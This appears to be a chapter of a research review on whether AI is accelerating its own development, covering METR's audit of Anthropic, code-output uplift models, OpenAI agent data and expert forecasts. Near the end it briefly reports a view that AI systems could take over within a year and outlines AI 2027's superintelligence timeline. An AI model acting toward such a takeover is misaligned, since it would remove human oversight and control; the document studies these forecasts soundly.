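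### Designing experiments when the goal is fixed

AI does best when somebody else has chosen the problem and supplied a score to improve. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets eight tasks of this kind, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only designs experiments and interprets the results. A second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, so a model gains no advantage from being a better programmer. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same limits, and the models are compared with the best human attempt at each task.

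Jaffe and Sherburn measure judgement by the computing time it saves. If the human expert needs 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 each, while a human attempt cost $9,123. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

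The human authors rejected both of Opus 4.8's papers in the shadow evaluations, but the model has a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal's tasks, not far below the best human attempts. TasteVal therefore requires less of whatever the model lacked in the shadow evaluations. The obvious candidates are the ability to choose what to aim for and the ability to work without a reliable score.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested the second of these by hiding the scoring method in four of the tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The human experts could all see their scores, so we don't know how much worse they would have done without them.

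The three-month doubling time also makes progress look faster than the results do. Relative to the experts, the models' final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures can be right, because improvement usually flattens out towards the end of a run, and a slightly better method can then save many hours of computing.

Some of the models' weaknesses were ones a supervisor would try to correct in a student. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much a score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to see whether a gain was real. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature, and it found no component that was entirely new. But it found none in the human submissions either, so the lack of novelty may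 reflect the tasks more than the models.

In one published forecasting model, the chance that improvements in taste alone could sustain an explosion would rise from 51% to 88% if the recent trend carried over to research at the leading companies. Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that judgement improves as quickly on huge, messy projects as on small tasks with quick feedback.

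Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test closer to ordinary research. The company picked 129 moments in its researchers' real sessions with Claude when the researcher was about to take a detour. It gave various models the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and the later Mythos Preview won 64%.

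But those were moments when the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. An AI with these results would be worth consulting when a project has gone wrong, but a company would lose a lot by letting it overrule good researchers.

Companies may also be able to train judgement directly. *Import AI 469* (Clark, 2026) describes Faraday, a fairly small model that the startup Inherent trained to supervise larger ones, hoping it would develop research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that the leading companies have not yet trained models specifically for this skill. If so, the scores so far are a by-product of general progress.

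### Whether search can replace judgement

AI might not need good judgement to speed up research. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI is already good at this. Even if its judgement never improved, people could choose the directions and leave the rest to AI, and progress would still compound. A stronger version of the argument does without the people, because an AI can try nearly everything and keep what works if experiments are cheap and fast enough.

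A simple calculation shows how much testing an AI with no judgement would need. Suppose one idea in 50 works, good ideas always pass a test, and bad ones pass by luck 5% of the time. If the AI tests 1,000 ideas, the 20 good ones pass, along with about 49 bad ones. Testing those 69 again leaves the 20 good ideas and two or three bad ones, after 1,069 tests in all.

A researcher with better judgement, whose ideas work one time in ten, needs to test only 200 ideas to find the same 20 good ones. Nine bad ideas also pass the first test, so 29 ideas need a second test, for 229 tests in total. Better judgement therefore saves 840 tests. At $10 a test, that saves $8,400, which is less than the cost of one human attempt at a TasteVal task. At $1 million a test, it saves $840 million.

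Search can therefore replace judgement wherever tests are quick. In Kanke's study, where an experiment took at most 45 minutes, the auditors judged nearly half of the proposals worthwhile. An agent's inability to rank them would hardly have mattered, because it could have chosen at random and needed only about two experiments to find a worthwhile one, or about six to find one that was also ambitious and not obvious.

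More thinking may also reduce the need for experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran, it used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently but cost 53% more. The interval for the efficiency estimate runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may be no true gain.

The argument is weaker where the calculation assumes that the test measures the right thing. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score showing whether they had answered the question, and the closest thing to one was the AI reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if such a reviewer could reliably judge research, companies could use it to train better researchers quickly. But this reviewer was given only bad papers and rejected them all, so nobody knows whether it would recognise a good one.

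Testing an idea on a small model can also mislead researchers about whether it will work on a large one. Anthropic's agents found a very effective way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, but the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that the company sells. AI companies could measure how common this is, because each time they build a new model they learn which of the changes that worked in small experiments still help at full size. If most of them do, searching for improvements with small experiments can achieve a lot. If few do, somebody has to choose which changes to test at full size.

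A larger shadow evaluation would test the argument on open-ended questions. A hundred agents could work separately on the same unpublished question and then choose the best of their hundred papers. Experts who did not know who had written what would grade all of them, together with the human paper. At $3,000 each, the agents' credits would cost $300,000, which is little for an AI company, although the experts would need a lot of patience. There are three informative outcomes:

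- If the agents choose a paper as good as the human one, search has replaced judgement on that question, at a known price.
- If there are good papers among the hundred but the agents choose a bad one, search can find answers but someone else still has to recognise them.
- If none of the hundred is any good, the agents lack something that more attempts don't supply.

Repeating this on a few dozen questions would show which outcome is typical. Kanke's results look like the second outcome on a small scale. The third becomes more likely if the agents all have the same ideas, because a hundred attempts would then achieve little more than one. This is a real risk, since for one of Kanke's seven papers, the four larger models proposed experiments eight times in total, alone and in teams, and listed the same experiment first every time.

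## What is measured inside AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI know far more about their own progress than they publish. In 2026 both released figures on how AI is changing their research, and Anthropic also let outsiders examine its internal records. This evidence is the closest so far to a direct measurement of the self-improvement loop, although people still do an essential part of the work.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides its history into stages. Until 2023 its staff wrote code as other technology companies did. Then they began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 AI agents edited whole files. Agents now run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The company dates the final stage, in which Claude builds and trains its own successors, "20XX?".

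### Two years of progress in one

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of the computing power it used for training, internal analyses and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees but did not ask to try the unreleased models. It published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

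The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 once METR included the newest unreleased models. Anyone looking only at released models could have mistaken the change for a single jump when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, followed by progress at the old pace.

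Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the construction of the index. Under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. This problem of scale also weakened Thorstad's argument about hardware and intelligence.

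The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fitted well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. A jump could come from a larger model or a single good idea, and Anthropic might not be able to repeat it, whereas a steeper slope means that progress remains faster. On this reading, the lasting acceleration is smaller than 1.9, at 1.63.

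METR considered more than the index. It started from the view that diminishing returns would make a large acceleration surprising. Most of the staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Some colleagues disagreed.

All these figures concern well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade. METR warns that the index may overstate progress for this reason, and also because Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But the index may also understate progress, because it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

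### Was AI the cause?

METR, which had Anthropic's records for each area of training, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Models generally improve when companies train them with more compute, but steady growth in compute would produce steady progress. Compute could explain a doubled pace only if its growth had sped up.

This is a good answer to sceptics who credit the size of the training budget. It does not cover the computers that run experiments or AI agents, which Anthropic may have increased faster than its training budget. More computers for agents would count as part of AI's contribution, but more for experiments would be a separate cause.

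METR thinks that other factors played a large role in late 2025, but it estimates that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It describes this estimate as subjective and very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as it used to be, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 2.1 if the pace has tripled, and about 1.2 if it has risen to only 1.3 times its earlier level.

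METR's interviews suggest how AI might have had this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI, which is a reason to treat the 80% as a rough guess.

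The staff polls are much less useful. In informal votes on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. METR's own trial of programmers had already shown that people can badly misjudge such gains. In May, in a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

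A new way of training models could also explain faster AI progress, without AI helping researchers. In 2024 companies began training "reasoning models", which are rewarded for correct results and work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time these models appeared. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused the speedup.

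*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that its pseudonymous author began in 2024, breaks this acceleration down by company. The acceleration came mainly from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled. Neither company has doubled its pace twice. The author suggests that Anthropic may have gotten the benefits of reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

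A delayed benefit from reasoning training accounts for the timing, and we already know that such training can double the rate of progress. This explanation is also compatible with METR's view that AI was not the main cause at first. If it is right, Anthropic's line should stay straight after becoming steeper, as OpenAI's did. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the line should keep getting steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which favours AI assistance, but the period is short. Another year of scores would be much better evidence than more interviews.

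### Eight times the code

*When AI builds itself* reported that Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate AI's effect from this figure alone. Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not mean that Anthropic did eight times as much research.

Kwa begins with a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

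output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before they had AI. Kwa sets it to one half, roughly the median guess of the people he asked. If the amount of code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. Kwa calls this "researcher uplift", meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything 2.83 times as fast.

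The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between code and other work. Surprisingly, other values hardly change the answer:

| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

In the first row, coding and other work are poor substitutes, so researchers would move their time to other work as coding got easier. To produce eight times as much code, they would need AI to make coding more than 23 times as fast, which would free a great deal of time. In the last row, the two are good substitutes, so researchers would spend most of their time coding and need a much smaller speed-up to reach the same total. Because Kwa observes the total, the differences in substitution and speed-up nearly cancel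 out. They would cancel less closely with a different total.

Kwa then allows for AI helping more with unimportant code than with code where mistakes are serious, which lowers the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. He assumes throughout that AI helps only with coding. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as fast, the first estimate would rise to 3.22.

The mathematics is sound, but the eightfold figure may overstate the increase in useful work, because AI often writes more lines than a person would to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten programmers wrote about 1.83 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI, though with a wide margin of error. If that ratio held at Anthropic, the real increase would be about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate would fall to roughly 2.

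People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for following an agent's work and a program that redid a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. People may also write more code because coding has become more fun.

Nate Rush, a colleague, thinks these problems could sink the argument. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of it has very little value, eight times as much code becomes about 2.7 times as much useful code. The square root of that is 1.6. Kwa anticipates the objection about length, arguing that most of the rise came late. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and 8 times two quarters later. Newer models don't seem much wordier, so length can't explain most of the later increase. This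 is a good reply about length, but it doesn't address code that nobody needed, which probably increases as code becomes easier to produce.

A reader of the forum version of Kwa's post raised a more basic objection, based on experience in product development. Faster coding lets a team test more ideas, the reader said, but the team finds good ones about as often as before. If "as often" means the same number of good ideas per hundred tests, more tests still help, as in the search argument. If it means the same number per month, something other than coding limits the team, and the formula overstates the benefit of faster coding.

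Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5. This is well above an earlier outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times in early 2026, before the first Mythos model. It is below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported for that model. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes that gain as very unlikely if it means that everyone works as though they were four times as fast.

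Faster researchers do not speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because they still need computers. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research is proportional to

(researcher speed)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same computers, researchers who work 2.83 times as fast make progress only 1.77 times as fast. To double the rate of progress, they would have to work about 3.5 times as fast.

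We can also use the formula in reverse, to estimate researchers' productivity from METR's figures. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, its researchers must be about 2.6 times as productive, which is close to Kwa's best guess. If they were 12 times as productive, as they said on Slack, progress would be nearly four times as fast, far more than METR found. The agreement with Kwa is encouraging, but it depends on exponents that nobody has measured well, and his data are several months older than METR's.

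### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI has reported a much smaller acceleration, even though its researchers also use AI constantly. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, includes data on the work they give to coding agents. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may explain only part of the improvement.

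One can estimate how long a task the agents could do reliably from the two October figures. METR measures time horizons by assuming that each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. At the middle of the first range, about 2.8 hours, the odds are 46 to 54, or 0.85. At the middle of the second, about 5.7 hours, they are 35 to 65, or 0.54. Each doubling therefore cuts the odds by about 37%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, which requires a task about a tenth as long as 2.8 hours, or roughly a quarter of an hour. The same method gives a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours.

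Agents that are reliable only on tasks of a quarter of an hour can still speed up longer work if researchers can tell when they have failed. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and giving it to an agent and checking the result takes 20 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the person does the work by hand whenever it fails, the task takes an average of 20 minutes plus 54% of three hours, or just under two hours. The person gets through such tasks about 1.5 times as fast. At March's success rate of 23%, the person would have been only 1.13 times as fast.

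The gain disappears if checking takes as long as doing the work, or if mistakes go unnoticed. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain errors that take people considerable effort to correct. Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

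OpenAI's researchers nevertheless use agents heavily. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. Each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days every day, about 11 times as much as in May. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If agents can make up for losing 40% of a team, each remaining person does the work of about 1.7 people without agents. These answers are still opinions, but choosing between agents and colleagues probably makes people think harder than the emoji vote does.

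The same article compares the growth of OpenAI's scores on its own version of the Epoch index, 16.4 points a year since August 2025, with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The first rate is about 17% faster, whereas METR found an acceleration of 90% at Anthropic.

The comparison is weaker evidence against METR's result than it appears, because the two baselines differ. Epoch AI's estimate starts after reasoning models had roughly doubled the pace, while METR compares Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier, slower pace. OpenAI's average also starts nine months before the elevenfold increase in agents' work, so it would barely reflect a recent acceleration.

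But OpenAI's figure is evidence against the simple view that heavy use of agents doubles any company's progress. If the reasoning-model explanation is right, OpenAI's progress doubled in 2024, and agents have since added about 17%. If METR is right, the effect should become visible at OpenAI too. OpenAI's published averages can't distinguish between these possibilities, but its monthly scores probably could.

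### Why twice as fast is not yet an explosion

A single doubling of the pace of progress could be the start of an explosion or a one-time change, depending on whether the pace doubles again and how quickly. If an "old year" is the amount of progress Anthropic used to make in a year, the company has just made two old years of progress in one year, and that is now its pace.

- If each further doubling takes two old years of progress, the next one takes a year, the one after it six months, then three months. The pace would become infinite after two years, unless something such as a minimum generation time prevented it.
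- If the progress needed starts at four old years and doubles each time, every doubling of the pace takes two years.
- If it starts at six old years and triples each time, the doublings take three years, then four and a half, then nearly seven.

One observed doubling is consistent with all three patterns. The time a second doubling took would show which one the company was following. Naam estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, in which case AI's own contribution might never produce a second doubling.

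METR looked for reasons why progress might slow down and saw no evidence that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would become a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months. This matters because Whitfill and Wu could not determine from public data whether a shortage of computing power would stop an explosion. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its conclusion. Even if no bottleneck appears in those 12 months, one could still appear later, when AI has multiplied research labour much further.

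People also still run the research. METR's sources said that AI speeds up development mainly by assisting people, though its autonomous contributions may soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

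OpenAI is in a similar position. In September, the first instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* adds that agents rarely did high-level planning.

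There are signs, however, that AI is starting to contribute research ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports where OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind two recent models came from. They credited people with all of the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas. These are recollections from a few researchers, but they concern the kind of judgement that AI lacked in the shadow evaluations.

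### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that evidence remains secret. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR said the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

The independence of that judgement is open to question. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it needs their permission to see anything. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered one co-author a job during the project, which the co-author declined. METR now requires anyone in this position to withdraw. Its conclusion was still uncomfortable for Anthropic, which had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not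 yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher true figure as plausible.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, went further. She thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

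Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Its safety policy counts either observed or expected acceleration. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The difference matters because Anthropic had earlier described the standard as a lasting doubling of its pace caused by AI. METR's central figures imply that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is below that standard, but the upper end of its range would meet it. So Anthropic could reasonably deny having observed the doubling, and Cotra could reasonably think it had happened. Anthropic avoided having to settle the question by relying on expected progress. This also replaced a measurement that outsiders can barely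 check with a forecast they can't check until the next models arrive.

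## What experts forecast and how much that counts

Anthropic relied on a forecast when it announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold. Most people with a view on fast takeoff also rely on forecasts, usually other people's. Forecasts are weaker evidence than tests or measurements because nobody can check them until the date arrives and most forecasters have seen the same public evidence as everyone else. They still have some value as evidence if the forecasters have a good record or know things they can't publish.

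### The survey of AI authors

The largest survey dates from autumn 2023, before AI agents could do much research. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. About 300 of them rated how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion was to be "broadly correct". The argument was that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, "including further progress in AI", and that this loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

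The median answer was 41–60%, the middle of the scale, as it had been in 2016 and 2022. In all three surveys, a majority chose that answer or a higher one.

Two related questions asked what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 the median researcher gave these chances:

| Event | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Global technological progress speeds up dramatically | 20% | 80% |
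| AI becomes vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 60% |

The 10% is the closest thing in the survey to a forecast of fast takeoff, but the survey's two years begin only once machines can do every task, including wiring a house and performing surgery. An AI that could only do AI research might start an intelligence explosion years earlier, and that explosion could be over before the two years began.

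The answers may have stayed stable because researchers had a settled view that ChatGPT did not change, or because people who had hardly thought about the question kept choosing the middle option. Other answers in the survey suggest that many opinions were not very firm. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, though the two are nearly the same thing. Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part.

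The survey's respondents also underestimated AI in mathematics. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. About three years later, as Naam notes, OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof that settled one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry experts and superforecasters every month. Its first white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and this happened within a year.

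The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard coding problems would reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025, though that meant solving just five of fifteen problems.

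In spring 2026, the panel forecast when artificial general intelligence would exist, meaning an affordable AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance of it before 2100 and, if it did come, expected it in 2050. Strictly, this is a forecast of when most panellists will agree that such an AI exists, so the date will be later than the AI's arrival if experts are slow to agree. The question also didn't cover how fast AI would improve afterwards.

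METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot study that addressed the speed of progress more directly. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that the pace of AI progress would triple before 2029. METR measured progress in "effective compute", which combines bigger training runs with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown fourfold. The pace would count as tripled if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023.

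The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked how various test results would change these forecasts. If AI outdid human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18% and the experts' to only 20.5%. Superhuman scores on day-long tasks would change neither group's forecasts much, since many of the forecasters already expected such scores by 2027. These conditional forecasts are the most useful part of the study because they identify a result that would bring the two groups' forecasts close together. No published test has produced that result, and the agents in the shadow evaluations fell short even on six-day projects.

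The percentages mean little, because there were eighteen participants and their answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. Participants also understood the tripling differently. Experts generally took it to imply artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on whether it did.

### AI 2027 and its dates

The best-known detailed scenario of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It follows a fictional AI company through four stages:

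| Stage | What the AI can do | Date | Speed of research compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | the best programmers' work in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | all the intellectual work of AI research | August 2027 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 | 250 times |
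| Artificial superintelligence | every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 | 2,000 times |

The first date is based largely on data. The scenario extends the trend in METR's time horizons and adds an allowance for real work being harder than test tasks. The size of that allowance was a judgement.

The later dates depend much more on judgement. From August to November, research runs at between 25 and 250 times the human pace, so those three months contain between 6 and 62 years of ordinary progress. The final month contains at least 20 years of it, and possibly more than 160. Dating these stages requires estimating how long human researchers would need to get from an excellent AI researcher to superintelligence, and there is no record of anyone doing anything similar. The last stage also takes less time than one of today's largest training runs, so the scenario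 depends on models improving without being retrained from scratch. Chan and colleagues think this is possible but say it is unclear how far it can go.

The scenario does fairly well on the test for magic assumptions because it describes a mechanism, includes numbers, and gives dates that could turn out to be wrong.

People disagree about whether the forecast is on track. According to Naam, it implied that by July 2026 the best AI would succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about 11 hours. That spring, METR had measured about three hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A rule of thumb for converting scores on Epoch AI's index into task lengths gives about 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI described in September. If the rule holds, the forecast date was only about two months too early.

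Naam objects that OpenAI's agents, working on the company's real research, succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 15 minutes. The forecast was 44 times as long. *AI 2040*, a follow-up project, nevertheless says that events are closer to the scenario than even its writers expected.

Both sides have a point, because they are checking different claims. The scenario's forecast for test tasks looks roughly right. But the scenario then treats long time horizons on tests as a sign that AI will soon do a company's programming without help, and OpenAI's data are evidence against that inference. The two sets of tasks are not directly comparable, as Naam says, but a 44-fold gap is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

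In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's estimates imply that AI had made Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast by October. These measures differ somewhat, but they suggest that the early part of the scenario was not absurd. The next entry in the table requires a much larger speed-up, fivefold by March 2027.

### Opinion in late 2026

The most prominent warning is the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity. Chan and colleagues extend recent trends to suggest that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They call an intelligence explosion possible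 but don't give a probability, and they want governments to prepare for one.

The names show that some well-informed people take the argument seriously, but the paper's evidence has to be judged separately. Its estimates of the returns to research are based on Ho and Whitfill's work, and much of its evidence on automation comes from figures published by AI companies. Others interpret such figures differently. Chan and colleagues emphasise that the share of Anthropic's research work that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August, while Naam emphasises that Anthropic reported no research tasks that AI completed entirely by itself.

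In November several people revised their forecasts to expect faster AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz collects other revisions in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. Paul Christiano now thinks AI is on course for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz thinks there is a somewhat under 50% chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027, which is lower than the estimate of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

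Many of these revisions followed METR's report on Anthropic, so they are not independent. Ten people revising their forecasts after reading that report would not amount to ten pieces of evidence, and the public can't see most of the evidence behind it. Mowshowitz complains that the forecasters should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing their progress.

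Ege Erdil, who led the study that estimated returns to research in computer chess, expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. This forecast is sceptical by the standards of that month, but 20% is a very high chance for something so important within about two years, and nobody who gives those odds could think a fast takeoff requires magic.

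### Track records and incentives

Forecasters have erred in both directions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

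AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) makes prominent people look much worse. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September, four had failed, including a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. The site selects the predictions that drew the most attention, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of anyone's accuracy. It also counts a forecast as a failure whether the predicted event comes months late or decades late. Hinton's forecast was much further off than Amodei's. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic approved, so Amodei's forecast was early but not foolish, at least for his own company.

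A good record on short-term forecasts is also limited evidence about an intelligence explosion. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly right about results on tests related to AI research. Half of the respondents it describes expected human-level AI by 2030. However, anyone could have predicted those test results well by extending the existing trend, without knowing whether AI would later speed up its own development.

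Incentives affect both sides. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most of those at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said that their inside view had let them see earlier objections fail. They also said that strong believers tend to join the companies, and sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. Academics face other pressures, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

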